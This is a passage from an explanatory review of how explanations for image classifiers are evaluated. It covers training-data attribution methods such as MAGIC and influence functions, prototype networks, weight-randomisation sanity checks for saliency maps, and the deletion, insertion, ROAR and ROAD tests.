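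That is a good defence of using influence functions to find mislabelled images, since an image the network can fit only by adjusting its weights specifically for it will still stand out. It is a weaker defence of using them to tell whether a training image caused a prediction. People who ask that usually want to know what the network would have predicted if it had never been trained on the image, not what it would predict after the image's effect was partly removed.

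### Following the whole training run

MAGIC, a method by Ilyas and Engstrom, fixes everything random about training, such as the network's starting weights and the order of the images, so the finished network depends only on the training data. Each training image gets an adjustable weight in the training loss, which makes the test image's loss a function of these image weights. MAGIC computes the exact gradient of that function by backpropagating through every step of the training run.

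On a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, MAGIC scored 0.96 when 1% of the images were removed. TRAK scored about 0.25, as did EK-FAC, an influence-function method with a better approximation of H. MAGIC takes three to five times as long to explain one prediction as it takes to train the network, or about 15 minutes on one high-end graphics processor. TRAK and EK-FAC take 20 to 100 times as long as training for a single prediction, but they can reuse most of that computation for further predictions, while MAGIC has to go back through the training run for each one.

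In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this computation with a method called SPELL. One backward pass through training can measure influences for a combination of many test images, so SPELL makes a limited number of well-chosen passes and estimates the influences for each test image from the results. They tested it on 500 CIFAR-10 test images.

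| Method | Backward passes | Score, 1% removed | Score, 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Random combinations | 50 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

Accurate influence estimates for an image classifier are therefore possible, but they still take a lot of computation. They also require the full training recipe, including the order of the images, so an outsider who has only the finished network can't use MAGIC. The score falls as more data is removed because the gradient describes small changes, just as a pixel gradient does. The check removes 500 or more images at random, so a high score is good evidence for the estimates as a whole, but it doesn't confirm that removing only the top-ranked image would have changed the prediction.

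Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, question leave-one-out influence as a goal because it depends heavily on randomness in training and can miss the effects of groups of training examples. They trained language models with and without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether three influence methods could find those sentences. On average, the top-ranked sentences were relevant, but they didn't always contain the pattern or fact. A similar result for images would mean that an influential photograph might not show what the model learned from it.

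In *Responsibility*, Khadivpour, Banerjee and Guzdial (2022) keep a running total of how much each training image changes each weight, adding the size of the change, |Δw|, after every training step. To explain a prediction, they find the most strongly activated weight and show the training image with the largest total for that weight. On CIFAR-10, they gave these images to a second network that had to predict whether the first one was right. The second network did about 3% better with them than with images from influence functions, with nearest neighbours or with no explanation.

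This comparison used raw pixels to find nearest neighbours, so the result isn't evidence against neighbours chosen by embedding. The totals are also a doubtful measure of cause, because an image that raised a weight and later lowered it back would get a high total without having any lasting effect.

### Are the similar images at least of the right kind?

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) use a less demanding standard in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*. They check whether the neighbours depend on the learned weights and whether the top-ranked training example would make sense to a user. In the identical class test, that example must belong to the class the model predicted, since "this is a cat because it resembles this dog" would not convince a user.

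The identical subclass test is stricter. Hanawa and colleagues sort the original classes at random into two large groups and train a model only to tell the groups apart. If the test image is a cat, the top-ranked example must also be a cat, and a frog from the same group doesn't count. The table gives success rates averaged over six datasets, two each of images, texts and tabulated measurements.

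| Measure of similarity | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw inputs | 61.5% | 64.4% |
| Distance, last hidden layer | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | 87.1% | 73.8% |
| Dot product, last hidden layer | 57.9% | 28.4% |
| Influence function | 37.2% | 30.9% |
| Dot product of loss gradients | 70.1% | 40.3% |
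| Cosine of loss gradients | 99.6% | 75.3% |

The last hidden layer was much better than raw inputs at finding the right class but no better at finding the right subclass. One likely reason is that this layer keeps mostly the information used to compute class scores, which didn't require separating cats from frogs.

Dot products failed because, as image C illustrates, a few training examples with very large embeddings or gradients ranked highest for many test images, whatever their class. Influence functions have the same weakness because their formula is a dot product of adjusted gradients. This doesn't show that influence functions measure influence badly, because a mislabelled photograph from another class may well have a strong effect on a prediction, and it would fail both tests.

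Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine of the gradients, but its near-perfect result on the class test is partly built in. For a classifier with only one layer, they show that this measure equals

cos(r, r′) × cos(x, x′)

where x and x′ are the two inputs. The list r contains the model's probabilities for the test image, minus 1 for the label it predicted, and r′ is the same list for the training image and its actual label. With two classes, cos(r, r′) is exactly 1 if the labels match and −1 if they don't. The measure therefore looks up the training image's label, which a distance between embeddings doesn't do.

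A search limited to the predicted class would always pass the class test, even if it represented the model badly. Hanawa and colleagues present both tests as minimum requirements for plausibility, and a high score does not prove faithfulness.

### Networks that compare by design

Prototype networks avoid the gap between the explanation and the prediction by making the comparison part of the classifier. ProtoPNet, from 2019, is the best-known example. It computes an embedding for each cell of a grid laid over the image and compares these embeddings with a set of learned ones, the prototypes, each of which belongs to a class. It then calculates

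class score = Σⱼ wⱼ sⱼ, where sⱼ = the highest similarity between prototype j and any cell

During training, the method replaces each prototype with the closest embedding of a patch from a training image of its class. The network can then display that patch beside the matching part of the new photograph, such as one bird's head beside another's. Unlike a neighbour retrieved afterwards, the patch is used to calculate the prediction. But leaving its photograph out of the training set might not have changed the prediction much, because the method could have chosen a similar patch from another photograph.

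Critics object that the matched parts often don't look alike to people. The network measures similarity between embeddings, and two patches can have similar embeddings with nothing visible in common. In 2021, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that even faint traces of JPEG compression could mislead ProtoPNet's comparisons. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) cites other studies in which the highlighted region wasn't what the network used, or in which the match changed when only pixels outside the region changed.

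In their own paper, from November 2026, Tomczyk and colleagues tested how much prototype networks and related part-based classifiers rely on information from outside the parts they display. The problem is especially serious in vision transformers, because by the later layers the embedding at a bird's head may also describe its wings and the background. They therefore passed each region through the network with all other patches deleted. The table shows accuracy on photographs of 200 bird species.

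| Classifier | Original | Regions encoded alone | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet (transformer version) | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |
| Zhu and colleagues' classifier | 89.2% | 56.6% | 80.3% |

On the birds, three of the five classifiers kept slightly more than half of their accuracy, so Tomczyk and colleagues overstate the loss there when they say that such classifiers lose most of it. Their claim fits the results for aircraft and cars better, where only one of ten kept more than half.

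A network trained only on whole images may also fail on isolated regions because they are unlike its training images, much as black squares disrupted the predictions of the networks tested by Jain and colleagues. The last column gives results after retraining the final layers on isolated regions to address this problem. PDiscoFormer then recovered nearly all its accuracy, which shows that its regions contain enough information to identify the birds, but not that the original network relied on that information alone.

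A second test altered the photographs instead of the networks. Replacing a part's pixels with the average colour should remove the evidence the network attributes to that part, but in these five classifiers 66 to 86% of it remained. Most of the remaining evidence must have come from elsewhere in the image. The coloured patch probably supplied little of it, because only 6% remained in a classifier that can't mix information between parts.

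Tomczyk and colleagues built that classifier, IsoPartFormer, to avoid the problem. It encodes each part from its own patches and lets parts exchange information only in pairs. The class score is the sum of separate terms for the parts and pairs, so an explanation can list exactly what each one contributed. With a network the same size as PDiscoFormer's, it identified 90.7% of the birds, only 1.5 percentage points less than the same design with ordinary attention. Encoding the parts separately ensures that the evidence comes from the right place, but a person may still not see why two parts match.

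### Marking the part of a neighbour that matters

For ordinary classifiers, researchers have tried to show more specifically how retrieved neighbours resemble the test image by highlighting the corresponding parts in both. In the two-coordinate example, the highlighting should leave out what A shares with the test image, because the classifier ignores it. The method therefore has to check both that two regions are similar and that they matter to the prediction.

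Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, do this in three steps:

1. Use a saliency map to find the most important region of the test image.
2. Retrieve the 50 nearest training images and make a saliency map for each.
3. Among the regions of those images whose importance is more than 1/α of the highest value in their own map, show the one whose embedding is closest to that of the test region.

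With α = 5, for example, a region must be more than a fifth as important as the top region in its image. One version of the method uses cells of a convolutional network's last grid. Another uses segments of similar pixels and also works for transformers. In one example, a network misclassified a leopard as a cheetah, and the display paired three regions of the leopard with similar spots and body parts on cheetahs in the training images.

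Kenny and colleagues describe the matching region as the place where the network learned the feature. To test this, they hid the regions of the training images that their method marked as important, continued training the network on the altered images and measured its accuracy on new images. If the network had learned from those regions, hiding them should lower accuracy more than hiding random regions of the same size.

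Hiding every segment that supported the predicted class reduced accuracy on the bird photographs to 45.9%, compared with 61.6% for hiding random segments. On ImageNet, the difference was much smaller (65.7% against 68.4%), although the method hid about two thirds of each image. This test provides better evidence than similarity alone because it measures how changing the training data affects the network.

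But the experiment hid regions across the whole training set and measured overall accuracy. It shows that regions of this kind help the network classify birds, not that the network learned to recognise a particular leopard's spots from the cheetah shown. To test that, researchers would have to hide the cheetah's spots in that one training image, retrain the network and check its prediction for the leopard. The effect would probably be too small to distinguish from random variation between training runs, unless they fixed the randomness as MAGIC does.

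## Does the explanation change when the learned weights are replaced with random ones?

Researchers can test whether an explanation depends on what a network learned by replacing the learned weights with random ones and producing the explanation again. If the explanation stays the same, it must come from the input image, the network's design or the explanation method. Researchers have tried this on heatmaps, masked images and similar training images, and have disagreed since 2018 about how to interpret the results.

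### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests. In the weight randomisation test, they replace learned weights with random numbers. They usually start with the layer that computes the class scores and work down until no learned weights remain. This is called cascading or top-down randomisation. They also randomise each layer on its own, keeping the learned weights in the others, to see which layers an explanation depends on.

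In the label randomisation test, researchers train a second network on the same images with shuffled labels, so the network can only memorise which label goes with which picture. Adebayo and colleagues trained such networks until they got more than 95% of the training images right, although on new images they did no better than guessing. An explanation that looks the same for both networks can't depend on the real relationship between pictures and labels. This test takes much more work than randomising the weights. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) calls it extremely time-consuming, because networks learn shuffled labels slowly and need specially adjusted training settings.

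The main experiments used Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, which Adebayo and colleagues randomised in 17 steps. They also used smaller networks for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. They compared the maps by eye and with four measures:

- Spearman rank correlation, which ranks the pixels of each map by importance and compares the rankings.
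- The same correlation after dropping the minus signs, so that strong evidence for a class and strong evidence against it both rank high.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the values in small patches of the two maps.
- The correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of the edges in each map.

| Method | With random weights | After training on shuffled labels |
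|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map breaks up into separate areas |
| Guided backpropagation | No visible change | Some change, but most of the digit still counts as positive evidence |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Object stays visible, signs become random | Object stays visible, signs change |

Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also stayed the same when the weights were random. For a network that estimated children's ages from X-rays of their bones, guided backpropagation produced practically the same picture with completely random weights as with learned ones, so a doctor could not have used the picture to tell which network was trained.

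Adebayo and colleagues concluded that gradients and Grad-CAM pass this test and that the two guided methods fail it. But Grad-CAM's result depends on how similarity is measured. By SSIM, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as the guided methods' maps did. This may be because large parts of a Grad-CAM map are nearly flat, and two flat patches of similar brightness have a high SSIM score.

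### Why the object stays visible

The mixed result for gradient times input is easiest to see in a classifier with two input pixels and no constant term. Suppose the image is (1, 0), the learned weights are (0.8, 0.3), and the random weights are (−0.5, 0.9).

| | Learned weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.8, 0.3 | −0.5, 0.9 |
| Gradient times input | 0.8, 0 | −0.5, 0 |
| Gradient times input, drawn without signs and rescaled | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

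With random weights, the second pixel has the steepest slope, so the gradient map changes. Gradient times input gives the second pixel zero for both networks because the pixel is zero. All the attribution goes to the first pixel, as evidence for the class in one network and against it in the other. A heatmap that shows only the size of each value is therefore identical for the two networks. Integrated gradients from a black baseline gives the same values as gradient times input here, because the slope of a weighted sum is constant.

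The same thing happens in photographs. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied one image by two different sets of random numbers, and the image's structure dominated both products, especially when many of its pixels were zero. In the Inception v3 maps, a bird remained recognisable after they randomised several blocks of the network, although the signed rank correlation with the original map had dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

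### Edges without any training

Of the methods tested, guided backpropagation and its variants produced the maps most like the output of an edge detector. Adebayo and colleagues explain how a network that has learned nothing can produce such maps. Their example is a network that slides one small filter over the image, sets negative outputs to zero and adds up the rest.

This example uses a single row of pixels that continues in both directions, with brightness 1 on the left and 3 on the right, and a filter with the arbitrary weights −1, 2 and −0.5.

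| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 | Pixel 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Filter output | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| After the ReLU | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Gradient of the total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The gradient differs only around the edge, where one unit has switched off. Other random weights would give different gradient values, and some would produce no change at this edge, but the gradient would still be constant inside a uniform area. So even a plain gradient map can trace contours because of the network's design.

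### Signs, shared zeros and the choice of measure

An earlier paper by the same group had made a stronger claim. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, reported that random and learned weights give explanations that are similar both to the eye and by measurement. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, traced this result for integrated gradients to two choices in the analysis. (Both had helped to invent the method.)

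One choice was to drop the signs, and the other was to include pixels whose importance is always zero. About 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, and integrated gradients from a black baseline gives every black pixel zero, whatever the weights. These shared zeros inflate the rank correlation. Two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if the same half of their entries are set to zero.

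When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 as soon as they randomized the top layer. When they included all pixels and kept the signs, it fell to zero. The correlation of 0.4 in the first case comes from multiplying by the image, since two sets of random numbers multiplied by the same digit have an average correlation of 0.42.

This is a good defence of the numbers that integrated gradients computes, but not of heatmaps that leave out the signs. Sundararajan and Taly agree that displays need more work and say they have not shown that the method is trustworthy. In their later paper, Adebayo and colleagues report the correlation both with and without signs.

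Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, computed integrated gradients for an Inception network with and without the final multiplication by the pixel's distance from the baseline. Without the multiplication, the maps looked random from the third step of the cascade, and their SSIM with the original map was about half as high as with it. Spearman correlation fell to about zero for both versions after the first step. Whether the multiplication appears to matter therefore depends on the similarity measure.

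For a network that judged whether film reviews were positive, both versions changed when the weights were replaced with random ones. A word's importance is summed over the many numbers that represent it, and positive and negative values tend to cancel, so results for images don't automatically apply to text. For images, Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend drawing the map with and without the multiplication to show how much of the map comes from the photograph.

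### When both networks should give the same map

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, question the choice of images. An MNIST picture contains only a digit. A correct map for a trained network marks the digit, but a random network also responds to the digit because nothing else is there. The two maps may therefore look alike even if the explanation method works perfectly. ImageNet photographs often have the same problem, since many show a single object in the centre.

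They therefore designed tasks for which the correct map is known and differs from the map a random network would produce. In one task, they joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon. Only one photograph in each pair came from the five classes that determined the label. They trained a ResNet-18 on these pairs to about 77% accuracy. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation then marked only the relevant photograph, while maps from a random network marked both photographs. In another task, they added shapes to images of digits and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. For each network, both methods again marked the object that network was trained to name.

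Guided backpropagation therefore depends on the weights to some extent, so the claim that it is independent of the model is too strong. But Yona and Greenfeld support this with only a few example images, from tasks chosen to make the difference visible. For an ordinary photograph of one object, the case Adebayo and colleagues tested, the map looks much the same whether the weights are learned or random. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones, since both methods pass on their tasks.

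### What survives in a partly random network

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports that two kinds of test give conflicting results. Guided backpropagation and LRP change little when the top layers are randomized, which counts against them. But when the researchers blurred the regions that each map ranked highest, these methods were better than gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients at finding regions that affected the prediction. Several of the researchers helped invent LRP and so had a stake in the result, but others can check their argument independently.

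Part of the disagreement comes from noise. SSIM includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much the values vary within a patch of each map, σ_AB measures how closely they vary together, and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, σ_AB is about zero and so is the score. A method that ignored the network and drew new random speckles each time would therefore get an almost perfect result. Gradient maps of deep networks are speckled too, which gives them an advantage that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

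The rest comes from the lower layers, which top-down randomisation leaves in place. If they don't respond to a patch of lake or grass, the upper layers can't use it, whatever their weights, so a faithful map should leave that patch blank before and after randomisation. Strong activity in the lower layers also tends to stay important. Suppose two units with activities of 10 and 1 feed into a unit whose weights are drawn from the same bell curve. The weaker unit contributes more only if its weight is over ten times as large as the other's, which happens about 6% of the time.

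Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activity past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, many of the class scores stayed close to their original values. A faithful explanation should hardly change in that case either.

Binder and colleagues accept that explanations should depend on the weights, but they would use the test only to pass or fail methods, not to rank those that pass. This seems right for partly random networks. However, their argument about the lower layers doesn't apply at the end of the cascade, where all the weights are random. Guided backpropagation pictures of ordinary photographs still looked the same at that point.

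### Revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried several repairs to this test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The simplest is to randomise the layers starting from the one nearest the input, which disrupts the whole network from the first step. The explanations from every method they tested, including guided backpropagation, then changed more. The differences between methods shrank, but their ranking changed only slightly.

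Their Smooth version averages each explanation over 50 slightly altered copies of the image before comparing the maps, to reduce the advantage of noisy methods. Gradient-based methods did worse under this version. On a VGG16 network, the largest gap in SSIM between methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34, so noise accounted for only part of it. The averaging also means that the test evaluates a smoothed map, not the raw gradient map a user may see.

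Their Efficient version doesn't compare two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the values of each map into 100 bins and computes the entropy,

ξ = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of pixels in each bin. Entropy is low if most pixels have nearly the same value and high if the values are spread evenly over the bins. The score is the relative increase from the trained network's map to the random network's map:

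(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

If the entropy rises from 2 to 2.5, for example, the score is 0.25. Hedström and colleagues expect a faithful explanation to become more disordered when the network does. But the entropy doesn't depend on where the values are in the map, so if the same values moved from the dog to the grass, the score would be zero, just as it would be if the map hadn't changed.

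The Efficient version ranked guided backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original conclusion. In some settings, it also ranked Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a form of LRP below a map of random numbers. Hedström and colleagues then measured how reliable each test was, using a score with a maximum of 1 that falls if small disturbances alter the results or large ones don't. Across settings, the original test scored 0.52 to 0.69, the Smooth version 0.53 to 0.69, and the Efficient version 0.55 to 0.74. These improvements are small, and none of the three tests is reliable enough to settle which method is best. The explanations from all ten methods changed to some degree, so Hedström and colleagues say all ten pass the yes-or-no test.

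### How researchers use the test now

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists weight randomisation among the standard measures of fidelity. But researchers still differ on which layers to randomise and how to compare the resulting heatmaps.

*Playing the network backward* (2026) reports results for fully random networks. It uses HOG and rank correlation without signs instead of SSIM, because of the objections to SSIM by Binder and colleagues. But Hedström and colleagues note that rank correlation also favours noisy maps, so replacing SSIM doesn't remove the problem.

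*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises only the last three layers of a VGG16, as one of several diagnostics. The maps from SplitLRP, a variant of LRP, barely changed, with a HOG similarity of about 0.99 and a rank correlation of about 1.00. Since the convolutional layers kept their learned weights, this could be a fault in SplitLRP or the kind of similarity that Binder and colleagues consider legitimate. Randomising the whole network would help to distinguish the two. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) shows a milder case in a picture of a sea lion. As randomisation moves down the network, the animal's shape disappears from the map before the fine edges do, because the layers that detect edges are randomised last.

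*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises the weights of ten randomly chosen layers and defines the change as 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between the maps before and after. In the two-pixel example, the maps (0.8, 0) and (−0.5, 0) have a correlation of −1, so the change is 0 by this definition, even though evidence for the class has become evidence against it.

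The choice of measure also matters in *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which tests a vision transformer that produces its own importance map. After full randomisation, only 10.9% of the patches in the top tenth of the old map were also in the top tenth of the new one, about what chance would give. The two maps still had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which would look like a clear failure on its own, but cosine similarity is misleading for maps whose values are all positive and nearly equal. For instance, the maps (10, 11, 10, 10) and (10, 10, 10, 11) have a cosine of 0.998 but different brightest pixels. RISE also had a cosine close to 1 in these tests, as expected for a method that gives even irrelevant pixels a high value.

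The test also works on masked images. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) searches for a mask that preserves the network's output. On 100 ImageNet photographs, the masks for the trained network and for a fully random one had a correlation of only 0.28, and the regions they selected shared about 4% of their combined area. These masks evidently depend on the weights, even though they can look like the output of an edge detector.

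### Similar training images from a random network

A random network can also find training images that look like the test image. Consider one layer that multiplies an image x by a table W of independent random weights with mean zero and variance σ². If the layer has m units, the average squared distance between the embeddings of two images x and y is

E‖Wx − Wy‖² = mσ²‖x − y‖²

Averaged over random weights, the squared distance between two images' first-layer outputs is proportional to the squared distance between their pixels. If the layer has many units, the actual distance is usually close to this average, so comparing its outputs gives roughly the same neighbours as comparing raw pixels. Later layers distort the distances, but two nearly identical photographs still tend to get similar embeddings. Raw pixels alone often retrieve an image of the right class, so a plausible row of neighbours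 is not evidence that the network learned anything.

Hanawa and colleagues adapted the weight randomisation test. They ranked all the training examples by similarity to a test example, once with a trained network and once with one with random weights, and computed the correlation between the rankings. They repeated this ten times on each of their six datasets, with 500 test examples each time.

| Measure of similarity | Result |
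|---|---|
| Raw inputs, any measure | Failed |
| Distance or cosine, last hidden layer | Passed |
| Dot product, last hidden layer | Failed |
| Distance, cosine or dot product, all hidden layers | Failed |
| Influence functions and other gradient-based measures | Passed |

Measures that compare raw inputs fail automatically, because the network plays no part in the ranking. For the other measures that failed, the result depended on the task, as it does with heatmaps. Measures that used hidden layers had correlations close to zero on CIFAR-10 photographs, but some had correlations above 0.7 on MNIST and a set of vehicle measurements. Hanawa and colleagues failed a measure if it was insensitive to the model on some datasets, even if it did well on others. Measures that combine all hidden layers may fail because the early layers stay close to the pixels.

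A low correlation suggests that the ranking as a whole depends on the learned weights, but users see only the first few images. Three images could stay at the top of a list of thousands without noticeably raising the correlation. To check a particular display, one can retrieve the same number of images with a random network and see whether any of the displayed images reappear.

### What passing the test proves

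An explanation must depend on a network's weights to be faithful to what the network learned, but this dependence does not guarantee that it is faithful. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, makes the same point about correctness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* adds that a method can pass both the weight and label tests and still be useless for the task at hand.

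For example, a program could use a network's weights as the starting number for a random number generator and draw the result as a heatmap. Changing a single weight would change the whole picture, so the program would pass this test, but its maps would contain no usable information about the prediction.

Established methods can also pass this test when their explanation of the trained classifier is wrong. In the two-ear classifier, the gradient is zero for both ears, so its map is blank and wrongly suggests that neither ear affects the score. Replacing the learned weights of 1 and 1 with random weights of 0.3 and 0.2 lowers the score to 0.5, which is below the cap, so the gradient becomes 0.3 for one ear and 0.2 for the other. The gradient passes the test because its map has changed.

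## Does the model's output depend on the regions that are highlighted?

A saliency map can change with the network's weights and still mark the wrong places, so researchers also test whether the marked regions affect the prediction. They usually remove those regions and run the classifier again. Other tests compare the map with an object a person has outlined, or use images and networks for which researchers know in advance what the map should mark. These tests often rank maps differently, partly because many also measure something other than faithfulness.

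### Deletion and insertion curves

Along with RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two scores that researchers still use widely. For the deletion score, software removes pixels from the most important to the least important, records the class probability along the way and computes the area under the resulting curve. Suppose it takes readings at only three points, with none, half and all of the pixels removed. If the probabilities are 1.0, 0.2 and 0, the area is

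½ × (1.0 + 0.2)/2 + ½ × (0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.35

A second map of the same photograph gives 1.0, 0.6 and 0, for an area of 0.55. The first map is better by this measure because removing the half it ranked highest took away more of the evidence.

The insertion score starts from a copy without the evidence, restores the most important pixels first and again computes the area, but a high value is good. The two scores can disagree, as the two-ear classifier shows when we divide its image into four equal parts (two ears and two pieces of background) and remove or restore one part at a time.

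| Order of importance | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Both ears, then the background | 0.375 | 0.875 |
| Left ear, background, right ear | 0.875 | 0.875 |

Deletion penalises the map that ranks the right ear last, but insertion doesn't, because the left ear alone already brings the score to 1. For the bicycle model, which needs both wheels, only insertion penalises a map that ranks one wheel last.

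Both scores depend only on how the map ranks the pixels. A map could give the top pixel ten times too much importance and still get a perfect result, so these tests don't check whether the values are shares of the model's score, as they are meant to be in integrated gradients.

Petsiuk and colleagues filled in the hidden pixels differently for the two scores. For insertion they started from a blurred photograph, because the classifier might label an oval region on a plain background as a balloon. For deletion they used a constant value, because a good classifier can often identify what a small blurred region contained.

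### Retraining after the removal

If the probability falls, the evidence may be gone, or the altered image may simply be unlike the training images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, try to separate the two with a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour. Do this for 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the pixels.
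3. For each percentage, train five new networks from scratch on the altered training images and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.

Low accuracy after the highlighted pixels are removed counts in the map's favour, but the accuracy depends heavily on whether the network is retrained on the altered images. When Hooker and colleagues removed a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained on such images reached 63.5%, so most of the original fall came from the images being unfamiliar rather than from lost information.

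A test of ROAR used artificial data with 16 measurements, only four of which carried information about the label. The test removed the measurements in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which would have made this ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 were gone.

On ImageNet and on collections of food and bird photographs, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking or an edge detector, and often did worse than the random ranking. SmoothGrad did not beat the random ranking either. Two of its variants did far better: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain the difference, but they noticed that the successful methods tended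 to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar division on CIFAR-10. With integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Grad-CAM and a mask search did best, possibly because their maps are smooth. The paper's own method did about as well as those two when its maps were smoothed.

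A basic limitation of ROAR is that it evaluates new networks rather than the one the map explains. Suppose a classifier recognises cats only by the left ear, though every photograph shows both ears. A faithful map marks the left ear. Once that ear is removed from all the images, a new network can learn to use the right ear, so accuracy stays high and the faithful map scores badly. Hooker and colleagues expect accuracy to fall sharply when the last of several interchangeable features is removed, and they remove different numbers of pixels partly to catch this. But such a fall shows which pixels contain information about the label, and the original network may have used only some of them.

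### When the holes give away the label

Retraining also lets a network learn from the holes left by removed pixels. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. Removing the pixels that a good map highlights removes the object but leaves a hole on the same side, so a new network trained on these images can still get every one right.

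For CIFAR-10, a dataset of real images, a network was trained only on the shapes of the areas that the heatmaps marked for removal. With one method's heatmaps, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images. Much of what ROAR measures can therefore come from the shape of the removed area.

Their own test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the holes harder to see. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

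x = (sum of the four direct neighbours)/6 + (sum of the four diagonal neighbours)/12

If the direct neighbours all have the value 120 and the diagonal ones 60, the missing pixel gets 80 + 20 = 100. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, software solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't recognise the filled-in pixels by their regularity.

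Rong and colleagues compared eight methods by removing either the most important or the least important pixels first. A method that ranks pixels well should do well in both tests. When the removed pixels were filled with a constant value, the correlation between the two tests' rankings of the methods was about 0. With the new filling, it rose to about 0.6. The rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

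The filling could also change how the methods ranked. When the most important pixels were removed first, the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients ranked last among four versions if the filling was constant, but first with the new filling. The VarGrad version, which had done well in ROAR's original tests, fell from second place to last. When the least important pixels were removed first, the SmoothGrad version ranked first with either filling.

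### The advantage of blurry maps

ROAD doesn't remove every bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of removing parts of bird photographs at random. Neither method uses the classifier, so they should do equally well.

| Share of the image removed | Accuracy after removing random pixels | Accuracy after removing one random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
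| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Scattered holes leave most of the bird recognisable, while a rectangular hole can remove all of it. ROAR therefore favours maps whose high values are close together, which probably explains some of the difference between scattered gradient maps and methods that remove whole objects. On each of three datasets, the smoothness of the maps alone accounted for 82 to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods.

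Song and colleagues then found that blurring the maps slightly improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and in 78 of 81 with ROAD. ROAD may share the bias because an isolated pixel can be restored quite well from its neighbours, but the middle of a large hole can't. Blurring can't add information about the network to a map, so Song and colleagues conclude that a better result is not evidence that a map contains more information.

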